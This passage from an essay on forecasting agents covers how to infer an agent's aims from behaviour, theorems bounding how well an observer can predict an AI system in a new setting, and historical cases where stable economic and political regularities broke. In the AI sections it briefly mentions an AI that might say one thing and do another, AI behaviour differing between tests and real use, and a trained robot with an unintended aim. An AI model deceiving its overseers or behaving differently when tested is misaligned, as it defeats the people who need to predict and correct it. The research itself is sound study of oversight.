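
Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not help to choose between the three pairs in the table. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. Suppose the shortest program for the commuter's whole policy is 10,000 characters long. The program for any correct pair of aim and planner must be at least nearly that long, because a few extra instructions that apply the planner to the aim turn it into a program for the policy. But a few extra instructions also turn the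 program for the policy into a program for any of the three pairs, so all three are almost as short as a correct pair can be.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish an aim from its opposite. If a planner and a reward function together fit the behaviour, putting a minus sign in front of each gives a new pair that produces the same behaviour, because the two signs cancel. The new program is hardly longer than the old one. If the best account of the commuter is that she likes her job and plans her journeys fairly well, an almost equally simple account is that she hates her job and plans them fairly badly.

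Both results assume a programming language in which operations like adding a minus sign take only a short program. One could contrive a language that makes the right answer the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a reasonable account of a human being would be much longer than the three extreme ones, so a preference for simplicity would actively favour the wrong answer. Their main argument is that a reasonable account has to include many facts about people's mistakes. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The result about opposites is a serious problem even without this conjecture.

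Researchers who infer aims from behaviour have usually assumed that people choose the better option more often than the worse one and otherwise err at random. This assumption works badly when the errors are systematic. If a commuter always underestimates how long the drive will take, an observer who expects only random errors will conclude that the commuter likes being late.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result is less of a problem for forecasters than it may appear. They assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, which is enough to predict every action without knowing the agent's aims. The result directly affects people and machines that try to give the agent what it wants. Someone who works for the commuter without knowing whether she loves or hates the train could do her great harm.

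The forecaster needs to separate the aim from the planner when one changes without the other. Suppose the commuter gets an app that helps her serve her own aims better. She will keep taking the train if she likes it, but will stop if she dislikes it and has been choosing badly. The forecaster also needs the distinction when the record leaves out some situations, as every real record does, because he must then use an aim and a planner to predict her choices in them.

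Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. The observer cannot derive these from behaviour alone. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions. Dennett's rules for ascribing beliefs and desires can serve as such assumptions. They rule out the commuter who always picks what she likes least, because nobody ought to want such things or decide that way.

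How well these rules work for an unfamiliar agent depends on the reason for expecting it to behave as they describe. For creatures on another planet, Dennett's reason was that natural selection would have favoured those that respond suitably to common events in their environment. Training similarly favours suitable responses in an AI system, but only in the situations that occur in training. The robot in the maze responded suitably in training and still had an aim that nobody intended.

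### Two models of one doctor

If a forecaster does know the aim, he still has to know what the agent believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how well an observer could then predict an AI system in a new setting. They make assumptions that favour the observer:

- The AI has a world model, meaning a set of causal relations that specify how each variable depends on others and on hidden factors.
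- The model is grounded in the observed setting. For every decision the AI could make there, it assigns the correct probabilities to everything recorded.
- The AI always chooses the decision that has the highest expected utility according to its model.
- The observer has unlimited data on the AI's circumstances, decisions and utility (a number from 0 to 1), and the AI has tried every decision often enough for its effects to appear in the data.

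The observer cannot see the AI's world model, and different models may fit the same data. In the new setting, each model that fits implies a preference gap between any two decisions, which is the expected utility of the first minus that of the second. If the gap is above zero in every such model, the AI will not choose the second decision. Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision this way, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

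In the main example, an AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 for a disease. Blood pressure, which can be 0 or 1, affects the outcome. So does a hidden factor that divides patients into five equally common types. The AI is about to treat patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table gives the outcome for each type (1 is good, 0 is bad), first as observed and then under two world models with blood pressure fixed at 1.

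| Type | Observed blood pressure | Observed, treatment 0 | Observed, treatment 1 | Model A, treatment 0 | Model A, treatment 1 | Model B, treatment 0 | Model B, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

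Both models match all the observed data, in which treatment 1 is better by 0.6 to 0.4. Once the second drug fixes blood pressure at 1, an AI with model A expects 0.2 from treatment 0 and 0.8 from treatment 1, so it will choose treatment 1. An AI with model B expects 0.8 from treatment 0 and 0.4 from treatment 1, so it will choose treatment 0. The observer could not work out which model the AI has from its earlier choices, however many he had seen.

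### How far the data narrow the range

The data constrain the AI's choice a little. Patients of types 1 and 4 already had a blood pressure of 1, so the second drug changes nothing for them, and every model that fits the data predicts the same outcomes for them. The other three types make up 60% of patients, and nobody has seen how they respond with a blood pressure of 1.

Under treatment 1, types 1 and 4 do well and together contribute 0.4 to the average. The other types could add anything from 0 to 0.6, so the expected utility lies between 0.4 and 1. Under treatment 0, only type 4 is known to do well, which gives a range from 0.2 to 0.8. The preference gap in favour of treatment 1 could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the gap in favour of treatment 0 could be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Since both lower bounds are negative, the observer cannot rule out either treatment. He has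 still learned something from the data, since without it both bounds would be −1.

Theorem 1 generalises this calculation to any new setting that fixes some variables at known values. When the AI has no other information about the patient and outcomes are either 0 or 1, the lowest possible gap between a decision d and an alternative d* is

P(z and good outcome, under d) − [P(z and good outcome, under d*) + 1 − P(z, under d*)],

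where z is the value that the new setting imposes and the probabilities come from the observed setting. If the result is above zero, the AI will not choose d*. If it is not above zero for any d, some model that fits the data would lead the AI to choose d*. A cleverer analysis of the same data could not improve on this without further assumptions.

The formula shows how common the new condition must have been in the old data. Let q be the share of patients who already had a blood pressure of 1, and suppose the treatments do not affect it. Among these patients in the example, treatment 1 succeeded every time and treatment 0 half the time. The lowest possible gap in favour of treatment 1 is then

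0.5 × q − (1 − q),

which is above zero only if q is more than two thirds. If q had been 90%, the gap would have been at least 0.35, and the observer could have been certain that the AI would choose treatment 1. If q is one half or less, he can't rule out either treatment however large the difference in success rates, because the patients he knows nothing about could always outweigh the others. As q falls towards zero, both bounds approach −1. A background condition that never took its new value in the record is the limiting case, and there the data reveal nothing about what the AI will prefer.

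Theorem 3 covers the case where the AI learns that something will alter the way blood pressure arises, but not what or how. Under the theorem, the observer then cannot rule out any decision, whatever the data. The example suggests why. When the second drug fixed blood pressure at 1, types 1 and 4 stayed as they were, and their known outcomes kept the bounds above −1. An unknown change might reverse everyone's blood pressure, so that no patient's past outcome would still apply. The data would then fit both a model in which treatment 1 fails for everyone and treatment 0 cures everyone, and a model in which the opposite happens.

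Even a little information about the change can help. Suppose the AI moves to an older population. Both it and the observer know that 90% of these patients have a blood pressure of 1, compared with 40% before, but neither knows why. For patients with that blood pressure, Bellot and colleagues calculate a lower bound of −0.55 on the gap in favour of treatment 1, while the bound for treatment 0 remains at −1.

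### What else narrows or widens it

Watching the AI in several settings can make its choices much easier to predict. Suppose the new patients will all have a blood pressure of 1 and follow a low-salt diet, and that only 20% of patients in the ordinary data had both. With the same success rates as before, the lowest possible gap in favour of treatment 1 is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.7. If the AI has also worked in a trial that put everyone on the diet, and 90% of those patients had a blood pressure of 1, the lowest possible gap rises to 0.35, so the observer can rule out treatment 0. Theorem 2 gives the exact bound for any number of such settings. The observer may take the lower limit for one decision from one setting and the upper limit for the other decision from another, so an extra setting never widens the range. However, the AI's model has to be accurate in every setting the observer uses.

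Knowing the causal structure also helps. If no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and the outcome, patients who happened to have a blood pressure of 1 would show how the others would respond. The AI would expect a success rate of 100% from treatment 1 and 50% from treatment 0, so its choice would be certain. This assumption rules out models A and B, in which the hidden type affects both variables. Bellot and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that the hidden influence disappears within groups defined by some recorded variable, such as age, and show that it also tightens the bounds. Experimenters rely on similar assumptions when they adjust a result for measured differences between sites.

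The range widens when the AI's aim differs from the recorded utility. Suppose the AI has its own idea of a healthy patient, and the observer knows only that this idea agrees with the recorded measure in at least 90% of the cases that are good by that measure. The lower bounds then fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. Even with perfect agreement on those cases, the first bound would be −0.6, because the AI might also count as healthy some patients who are ill by the recorded measure. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's idea relates to the measure, both bounds are −1, which is the starting point that Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests.

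Mistaken beliefs have a similar effect. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the AI's probabilities to differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total, the bounds fell to about −0.55 and −0.88. They also considered an AI that reliably avoids a decision only if another is better by more than some margin. With a margin of 0.4, an observer who knew that treatment 1 was better by at least 0.35 could no longer be sure the AI would choose it.

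### From ideal maximisers to real agents

The negative results apply to real agents more readily than the positive ones do. If an observer cannot rule out treatment 0 for an AI that has accurate beliefs and never makes a mistake, he can hardly rule it out for one that might also be confused. The positive results hold only where their assumptions hold. An AI that follows a rule against risky treatments might refuse the one with the highest expected utility. Bellot and colleagues mention such agents as a limitation of their theory.

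However, a possible decision may still be unlikely. Models A and B have the same standing under the bounds, although in model B all three types whose blood pressure changes do badly on treatment 1 and well on treatment 0. A doctor might know of no mechanism that could produce this. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that the AI's model favours treatment 1, she can forecast that choice with 90% confidence while accepting that the data do not rule out the other. Her confidence comes from medical knowledge, and Norton thinks all induction depends on local facts of this kind. An observer can therefore reasonably expect much more than the theorems allow him to prove from behaviour.

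The theory also assumes that causes never form a loop, so it would not cover a bank whose forecasts affect the default rates it later learns from. It assumes unlimited data as well. Bellot and colleagues deliberately leave out the option of asking the AI what it would do, since an AI might say one thing and do another. People can do the same, but most forecasters would still ask the commuter about her car.

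For someone like the commuter, the hardest assumption to meet is that the agent has tried every option. She took the train on all 200 days, so her record doesn't show how well the bus would have served her, and the theory allows any value from 0 to 1 for this. The more regularly an agent chooses one option, the less its record shows about the others. She may also not be maximising anything. If she takes the 7.42 from habit, a small improvement in the bus service might make the bus the better choice without changing what she does. A forecaster would then predict her choice correctly from her record but not by calculating her best option.

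Developers can often put an AI system in the new setting and see which treatment it chooses, which observers of people cannot do. In the medical example, a simulation in which every patient's blood pressure is 1 could answer a question that no amount of ordinary data would. This test also depends on a background condition, that the AI responds to the simulation as it would to real patients. Researchers have measured how much AI models' behaviour differs between tests and actual use.

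## Historical data: how often stable relations break

Theory shows that a regularity can fail when a background condition changes, but measuring how often this happens requires historical records. Some of the longest are in economics, where governments have published figures on prices, jobs and money for decades. Anyone can check how well equations fitted to the early figures predicted the later ones. Because these figures combine the choices of millions of people, they are less erratic than one commuter's daily choices, but they don't show who changed their behaviour or why.

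### British money after 1971

In the 1960s, the amount of money that people and firms held in Britain moved fairly regularly with incomes, prices and interest rates. The Bank of England could use this regularity only if it lasted. In *The importance of money*, a 1970 Bank research paper, Goodhart and Crockett warned that trying to steer spending through very large changes in the money supply would require "considerable faith in the stability of the relationship" between money and interest rates. In March 1972 another Bank economist, L. D. D. Price, judged that equations of this kind explained the past well enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy", although they had already begun to fail.

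In a 1974 paper for the Bank, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Hacche documented the failure. He distinguished narrow money (M1), which people hold mainly to make payments, from broad money (M3), which also includes deposits that earn interest. In his equations, the amount of money people want to hold depends on real income, prices and interest rates. Each quarter they close a fixed share of the gap between their actual and desired holdings. For M3 the share was about 36%, so about 17% of a gap remained after a year.

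Hacche fitted the equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971, then used them to predict each of the next ten quarters. If the equations had still held, each one's prediction should have been off by more than twice its standard error in about one quarter in twenty.

| Measure | Quarters in which the equation predicted too little money | Quarters with an error above two standard errors |
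|---|---|---|
| M1 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| M3 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The worst errors were in forecasts of companies' holdings of broad money, which the equation underpredicted by more than 11% in the third quarter of 1973. Needham (2011), in *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s*, calls the Bank's equations "spectacularly wrong in 1972".

In September 1971 the government introduced a reform called Competition and Credit Control. Until then, the large high-street banks had agreed to pay interest on deposit accounts at 2 percentage points below the Bank of England's own rate, and had tied their lending rates to that rate too. The reform ended this agreement and abolished the ceilings on lending. The banks began to compete for large deposits, partly by issuing certificates of deposit, which are tradable receipts for fixed-term deposits. The private sector's holdings of these certificates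 rose from about £420 million in September 1971 to £1,470 million at the end of 1972.

The gap between the rates banks charged on loans and paid on deposits was therefore a background condition. It had barely moved in the 1960s, so the data contained almost no information about its effect. After the reform, the gap sometimes became negative for the most creditworthy companies. If such a company could borrow at 10% while banks were offering 11% for large deposits, it could borrow £1 million and deposit it at a profit. This would add £1 million to M3, although nobody would have any more to spend.

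Hacche had good reasons for blaming the reform. The equation for M1, which excludes interest-bearing time deposits, did best, and the equations for the holdings in which large deposits mattered most did worst. Canada had introduced similar reforms in 1967, and its money figures had moved in much the same way over the next two years.

Bank economists had examined the Canadian case before the British reform, and they expected a jump in lending. But they knew that lending ceilings had had no detectable effect on M3 in the British data, which suggested that removing the ceilings would not affect it much either. Those data covered periods with and without ceilings, but none in which banks competed for deposits, and the reform removed the ceilings and introduced this competition at the same time.

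### Repairing the equation

Hacche then refitted the M3 equation with data up to the end of 1972. The old form no longer made sense, because the new coefficients implied that any gap between actual and desired holdings would grow instead of shrinking. Adding the interest rate on certificates of deposit gave a sensible equation. But the estimated long-run increase in holdings from a 1% rise in real income had gone from about 0.5% to about 1%, so the added rate could not account for the whole failure. Hacche had also tried four ways of constructing that rate and kept the one that performed best, which weakens the evidence that adding it was the right correction.

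In *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money*, Taylor later fitted an equation for 1964 to 1985 that showed no break from the 1971 reform and forecast well for twenty quarters beyond the data used to fit it. His main innovation was to include the interest rate on new high-interest chequing accounts. A forecaster in 1970 could not have included it, because these accounts did not exist yet. An economist may therefore find a stable relation in hindsight that nobody could have used at the time.

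Other repairs did not last. According to *The long run determination of the UK monetary aggregates*, a Bank of England paper from 1989, many studies claimed to have found a stable equation, and later studies often began by showing its flaws. Even for M1, which had seemed a success, *A transactions demand for money*, published by the Bank in 1978, concluded that earlier studies had probably had too little data to identify a strictly stable relation.

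### Was this a case of Goodhart's law?

Secondary accounts disagree about which measure of money failed. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, names M0, a measure even narrower than M1, but Hacche's figures leave little doubt that the important British failure was in M3.

The episode also only partly fits Goodhart's sentence. The sentence concerns pressure "for control purposes", but Hacche notes that the Bank did not directly control the money stock. It had started to pay more attention to the monetary aggregates as indicators, but it still acted through interest rates. The relation broke when banks started to compete, and it might well have broken even if the Bank had ignored M3.

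In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart recalls that in most countries, not just Britain, the breakdowns before 1975 seemed most extreme for the aggregates that governments had chosen as targets. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 could have disturbed every aggregate, but they would not explain why the breakdowns were worst for the targeted ones.

Selection could still explain part of this pattern. Each country tended to choose the aggregate whose relation with incomes had looked most stable. Under the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, that relation would tend to deteriorate more than the others even without pressure. This could explain why a chosen aggregate stopped being more reliable than the rest, but not why it became less reliable than them.

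### The Phillips curve since the 1970s

Economists identified the background condition behind the Phillips curve before the relation failed. In the late 1960s, Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued that the curve would shift once people came to expect inflation. In the United States, unemployment rose from 3.5% in 1969 to 8.5% in 1975, while inflation rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. On the old curve, unemployment that high should have gone with very low inflation.

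This was a success for the theory, though not a clean test of it. The price of oil had roughly quadrupled in 1973–74, and such a rise increases both inflation and unemployment whatever people expect. The annual figures alone do not show how much of the shift came from oil and how much from expectations.

The opposite puzzle appeared after the 2008 financial crisis, when unemployment reached 10% but inflation fell much less than older estimates implied. Many economists concluded that the Phillips curve had become flatter. Jonathon Hazell, Juan Herreño, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson tested this in 2022 by comparing American states. People's long-run expectations of inflation depend mainly on national policy, so comparing states in the same year largely removes their effect. The slope estimated this way was small even in the early 1980s and had declined only modestly since. The researchers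 attributed most of the apparent flattening to expectations, which had moved a great deal around 1980 and hardly at all in later decades.

Inflation then rose to 9.1% in June 2022 and fell below 4% by the end of 2023, while unemployment stayed below 4%. A flat, stable curve would not have predicted either movement from unemployment alone. Pierpaolo Benigno and Gauti Eggertsson proposed in 2023 that the curve becomes steep when vacancies outnumber unemployed workers. That had seldom happened in the preceding decades, so a straight line had fitted well. In the same year, Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard attributed most of the initial rise to energy and food prices and to shortages of particular goods, and found that the tight labour market became more important later.

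If the curve bends, the next very tight labour market should bring high inflation even without an energy shock, but it need not if shortages were mainly responsible. One episode in which both conditions changed together is not enough to decide between these explanations.

### How a break test works

Economists know about money demand and the Phillips curve because these relations failed conspicuously, so these two examples are a poor guide to how often relations fail. A fairer estimate requires applying the same test to a large set of relations, chosen without regard to whether they failed.

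Keynes proposed splitting the data into sub-periods and comparing the results. A modern break test does this for every possible date and adjusts for having searched many dates. Suppose a commuter took the train on 90 of her first 100 working days and on 70 of the next 100, with the missed days spread evenly within each half. One way to measure the change is to divide the difference between the two rates by its standard error and square the result. This gives about 12.5 for a split after day 100, but only about 4.2 for a split after day 50, because the later period then includes 50 days of the old behaviour.

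An observer who had a reason to suspect day 100 in advance, such as a fare rise that morning, would call the change significant at the 5% level if the statistic exceeded 3.84. An observer with no date in mind can use the Quandt likelihood ratio test, which calculates the statistic for every day except those near the ends and takes the largest value. The largest of many values is often high by chance, so this test needs a higher threshold, nearly 9 in this case. The commuter's 12.5 exceeds both thresholds, and day 100 becomes the estimated date of the break.

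Nyblom's test is designed for coefficients that drift gradually instead of jumping once. A CUSUM test adds up an equation's errors in time order. While the relation is stable, positive and negative errors roughly cancel, but if their average shifts, errors of the same sign accumulate.

### How many relations are unstable?

Stock and Watson (1994), in *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, applied such tests to 76 monthly American series from 1959 to 1993, including output, employment, prices and interest rates. They chose the series to represent the relations forecasters care about. For each of the 5,700 ordered pairs, they fitted an equation that predicts one series from the previous six months of both.

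If every relation had been stable, the tests should have rejected stability in about 10% of the pairs. One version of Nyblom's test rejected it in over 70%, and the Quandt test in about 60%. The 1996 journal version, *Evidence on structural instability in macroeconomic time series relations*, also reports substantial instability in a significant fraction of the relations.

Instability varied between series. For five of the seven price series, the Quandt test rejected stability in all 75 equations predicting each series. Government spending and tax receipts showed hardly any sign of a break in the tests that used only a series' own past. Many of the estimated breaks fell in 1974–75 or 1980–81, and a few large disturbances could have broken thousands of overlapping relations, so the 5,700 results should not be treated as separate events.

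Stock and Watson also measured how much the instability harmed forecasts. They fitted sixteen models to data up to the end of 1978 and used them to make one-month-ahead forecasts until 1993. Some models kept their original coefficients. Recursive models re-estimated them every month from all the data so far, and rolling models used only the last ten or twenty years. The most adaptive models let the coefficients drift from month to month.

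The adaptive methods improved forecasts surprisingly little. In 57% of the pairs, the most accurate forecasts came from models with fixed coefficients or from recursive ones. Models that used both series and let their coefficients drift were most accurate in only 10%. The average squared error of the recursive model with two series was within 1.4% of that of the best of the sixteen models in half the pairs, and within 8.7% in 99% of them.

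The break tests suggest that changes were common over 35 years. The forecasting contest suggests that their effect on next month's figure was usually small, or at least that no available method could do much to correct for it. The contest compared the models only with one another, so it does not rule out that a forecaster who had known the dates and sizes of the breaks would have beaten all sixteen. The effects could also be larger over a decade than over a month, because small changes would have longer to accumulate.

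A statistically significant relation does not necessarily improve forecasts. The other series significantly improved the fit over the whole period in 58% of the pairs, but adding it to a recursive model made the forecasts more accurate in only 38%.

### Shifts in averages

Michael Clements and David Hendry studied why economic forecasts go badly wrong and concluded that the main cause is a shift in the average around which a series moves. A change in the slopes of an equation usually causes smaller forecast errors.

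Suppose that unemployment tends to return to 5%, and that half of any gap disappears each year. A model fitted to the record captures this exactly. Then the level it returns to rises from 5% to 9%, without the forecaster knowing. The table leaves out random disturbances and compares the old model with a no-change forecast, which predicts that the next value will equal the last one observed.

| Year after the shift | Actual unemployment | Old model's forecast | No-change forecast |
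|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 6% | 7% |
| 3 | 8.5% | 6.5% | 8% |
| 4 | 8.75% | 6.75% | 8.5% |

The model is wrong by 2 points in the same direction every year because it keeps predicting a return towards 5%. The no-change forecast, which contains no theory of unemployment, is equally wrong in the first year, but its error then halves each year.

Now suppose the average stays at 5% and only the speed of return changes, so that a tenth of any gap disappears each year instead of half. The old model's forecasts are still nearly right when unemployment is near 5%. They are worse when it is further away, but they are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and the errors do not accumulate.

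With random yearly disturbances and no shift in the average, the no-change forecast's average squared error in this example would be a third larger than the correct model's. Which forecast to use therefore depends on how often the average shifts. A forecaster can also keep the model and add the model's recent average error to each new forecast, as the forecasters Lucas praised did, but neither this method nor the no-change forecast predicts the shift itself.

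Clements and Hendry's conclusion seems to conflict with the results of Stock and Watson, whose CUSUM tests seldom rejected stability. These tests are designed to detect shifts in averages, and Stock and Watson concluded that such shifts were not a major feature of their data. Much of the difference may arise because they converted most series into monthly changes, where a permanent jump in a series' level appears as only one unusual month. The tests could still have detected a lasting shift in a growth rate.

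The two studies also had different aims. Stock and Watson counted relations in which coefficients had changed, even if the change hardly affected the forecasts. Clements and Hendry wanted to explain large and persistent errors. Hacche's M3 equation made such errors, with forecasts that were too low in nine quarters out of ten.

### Does the Lucas critique show up in the data?

A break in a relation supports the Lucas critique only if a policy change caused it. Economists have tried to test the critique by comparing two equations, one for how the policy variable behaves and one for how people respond to it. If the critique applies, the second equation should change when the first does. If only the first changes, the critique had little force in that case. For example, an economist might find that a central bank began to set interest rates differently in 1980, but that households' borrowing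 kept the same relation to the interest rate.

Neil Ericsson and John Irons surveyed this evidence in *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995). They found that few of the many articles citing Lucas had tested his claim, and they found little evidence in its favour. Jesper Lindé replied in *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (2001) that the tests were too weak. He simulated data from a model economy built so that the critique held, and found that the usual test often failed to detect it in samples of realistic length.

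A test's power is the probability that it detects a real effect. If economists test ten relations that have all shifted, and each test has 20% power, they should expect to miss eight of the shifts. They could easily report that most relations had survived the change of policy. Lindé's objection shows that the surveyed results would look much the same whether or not the relations had shifted.

The objection is also weaker for larger shifts, because they are easier to detect. The evidence therefore counts more against large and frequent effects than against small ones. Olesen (2016), in *The Lucas Critique*, argues that governments nearly always change policy in small steps, and if he is right, we should expect small effects. He accepts Lucas's argument in principle but thinks it matters less for small changes than for radical ones, and less in the short run because households and firms take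 time to adjust.

That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence so far, but it offers little reassurance to anyone forecasting the effects of a radical reform, because a record of small changes contains few such cases. The British reform of 1971 was a substantial change for the banks.

### Stock-market predictors before and after publication

Economists can rarely date when people learned of a regularity and could start to exploit it. For regularities in share prices, they can use the date a journal published the finding. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff used this approach to study 97 company characteristics that researchers had reported as predictors of share returns. For each characteristic, they measured the return from buying the shares predicted to do well and selling those predicted to do badly.

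They compared returns in three periods. The first was the period covered by the data the original researchers had used to find the predictor. In the second, between the end of those data and publication, few investors would have known of the result. In the third, after publication, anyone could trade on it. Compared with the first period, the average return was 26% lower in the second and 58% lower in the third. A strategy that had earned 1% a month in the first period would on average have earned 0.74% in the second and 0.42% in the third.

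McLean and Pontiff treat the initial fall of 26% as an upper limit on the effect of statistical bias. Researchers report the predictors that worked best in their data, and some of those worked by luck, so returns would fall in new data even if no investor changed anything. The effect of bias could be smaller than 26% because some investors may have heard of the results before they appeared in print. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the predictor and bought the underpriced shares, which raised their price and removed part of the gain.

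Other details support this interpretation. Returns fell more after publication for predictors that had looked more profitable, which investors had more reason to exploit. The decline was also smaller where trading was costly or risky. Publication thus turned the finding into a reflexive prediction, but only partly, since some of the return survived on average.

Later work has questioned both parts of the division. Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann estimated in 2020 that statistical bias accounted for only about 12% of the original returns, which would attribute more of the decline to investors. The same year, Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang re-tested 452 predictors, giving less weight to the smallest companies, and found that about 65% failed the usual significance test. The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. A predictor may be real among tiny companies but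 worth little to a large investor.

In 2020, Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller extended the comparison to 39 national stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. If learning alone were responsible, investors should have exploited the same predictors abroad. Perhaps trading on them was harder elsewhere, or something else about American markets changed in the same decades. The American evidence remains the best measurement of what happens when people learn of a regularity, but the 32-point estimate comes from one market and does not necessarily hold elsewhere.

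### Social scientists against simple rules

Experts on human behaviour might be able to tell when a pattern is about to break, even if a statistical model cannot. Igor Grossmann and colleagues tested this in a forecasting tournament, reported in 2023 in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*. In the first round, 86 teams received past data on measures such as life satisfaction, political polarisation, the mood of social media posts, and racial and gender bias in the United States. They submitted monthly forecasts for the year from May 2020. A second round, with 120 teams, followed six months later.

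On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public, or than simple statistical rules such as the historical average, a straight-line trend or a no-change forecast. Teams did better if they knew the subject, relied on past data and used simpler models.

The year was unusual because the pandemic had just begun. Knowing the causes of behaviour should have given the experts the greatest advantage over rules that ignore causes during such an upheaval, so the difficulty of foreseeing the pandemic's effects does not fully excuse them. The result shows that, on average, these teams' knowledge of society was not enough to predict which patterns would change, in which direction and by how much. It does not show that people's attitudes were stable or that the simple rules were good.

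### The cause of a break, and conditions that never changed

A break test can show when a relation changed without showing why. In *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation*, Castañeda and Guerrero (2019) give the example of a new fuel tax after which people cut their consumption by more than past price changes would suggest. People may take the tax as a sign of hard times and save more, the tax may make them care more about the environment, or anger at it may spread among them until it becomes a boycott. The drop in fuel use and the result of a break test could be the same in all three cases.

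The next forecast depends on which explanation is right. If people were saving because they feared hard times, they will buy more fuel when the economy looks safer, but they may not if they have come to care about the environment. To tell these cases apart, a forecaster needs other evidence, such as what people did with the money they saved or what they said when asked.

We can learn even less from the records about the effect of a condition that has never changed. No test of British data from before autumn 1971 could have measured how much more money companies would hold once the large banks competed for it, because those banks had not yet done so. In 1969 the Bank of England tried to find out from the banks how they would operate without their agreement on interest rates, but learned nothing.

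## Case reports: three forecasts that failed

When a single forecast fails badly enough, people investigate it. They read the forecaster's papers, look for what changed, and sometimes find out why the agents acted as they did, which is seldom clear from aggregate records of money and prices. Investigators have done this for an American judgement about Soviet policy in 1962, the models that predicted mortgage defaults before the crisis of 2007, and Google's estimates of flu from internet searches. In each case we can ask what regularity the forecaster relied on, which background condition that regularity depended on, whether anyone could have seen the condition change, and whether something else explains the failure.

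### Soviet missiles in Cuba

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union was sending large amounts of military equipment to Fidel Castro's Cuba. On 19 September the American intelligence agencies issued a secret estimate of its purpose, CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). They concluded that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They acknowledged that installing medium-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviets a considerable military advantage, but thought a submarine base more likely than missiles, and wrote that either would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". On 14 October an American spy plane photographed missile sites in Cuba. Two weeks later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

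Sherman Kent, who headed the office responsible for the estimate, defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He explained that the estimators relied on the caution Soviet leaders had shown in earlier Cold War crises. They also assumed Moscow knew how angry Americans were about Castro. They therefore thought Moscow would not risk putting missiles in Cuba, and Kent wrote that the pattern of Soviet policy pointed strongly to that conclusion.

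Kent also listed the conditions under which a foreign leader will act as expected: he is sane, has to discuss the decision with advisers, knows his country's traditional interests and policies, and is well informed. Kent thought estimators could be fairly confident as long as such conditions held.

Kent suspected that the last one had failed. Perhaps the Soviet leaders had taken American setbacks at the Bay of Pigs, in Berlin and in Laos as signs of weakness, and perhaps they had ignored their own ambassador in Washington because they trusted stolen documents more. On this account, Khrushchev misjudged the American reaction, which the estimators had predicted correctly. Kent concluded that the estimators missed the decision because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

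### Testing Kent's defence

Part of the defence is sound. In the six months before 14 October, the agencies collected more than a thousand reports from human observers. The CIA's inspector general later found eight that could have pointed to strategic weapons. Kent thought only two or three of these should have made anyone hesitate, and none of them had arrived by 19 September. The aerial photographs taken in September showed no missile sites, and they repeatedly proved observers on the ground wrong.

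The forecast's weakness was that it depended on an assumption about Soviet beliefs. The estimate states only that the Soviets "evidently" recognised the danger of provoking an American intervention. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, points out that nothing in Kent's article suggests anyone checked whether the Soviets understood how strongly Americans felt about Castro. Being right about American anger was therefore not enough. Kent wrote that the American reaction had in a way validated the estimate after the fact, but the estimators had to predict what Moscow would do, and showing that it acted unwisely does not make their prediction any better.

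Smith also reports a different account of Khrushchev's motives, based on the work of the historian John Lewis Gaddis. Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive, not weak, and feared that it would invade Cuba. He expected that the Americans would not dare to act once the missiles were operational. If so, the estimators had identified his main aim correctly but thought missiles would defeat it. Kent concedes that they did not go on to argue that Moscow might see long-range missiles as a stronger deterrent.

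The record of Soviet caution could not have shown whether Moscow would put missiles in Cuba. A government that avoids all large risks and one that avoids only unnecessary risks might have behaved identically in the earlier crises. They would behave differently if they thought they would probably lose an ally by doing nothing. On Gaddis's account, the background condition that mattered was how safe Moscow believed Cuba to be without missiles.

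One senior official, CIA director John McCone, did expect the missiles. On 10 August he told a group of the president's advisers that the Soviets would take the risk, and he kept to this view when Kent disagreed. According to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis September 1962*, he cabled from his honeymoon in France on 16 September that the Soviets might bring in missiles secretly if Cuban air defences kept American planes away. His warnings show that the change was imaginable, but we cannot tell from this case how often his other warnings came true, so it does not show that he had a reliable way of foreseeing such changes. Somebody in a large organisation usually disagrees with the forecast, and after a failure people remember whoever was right.

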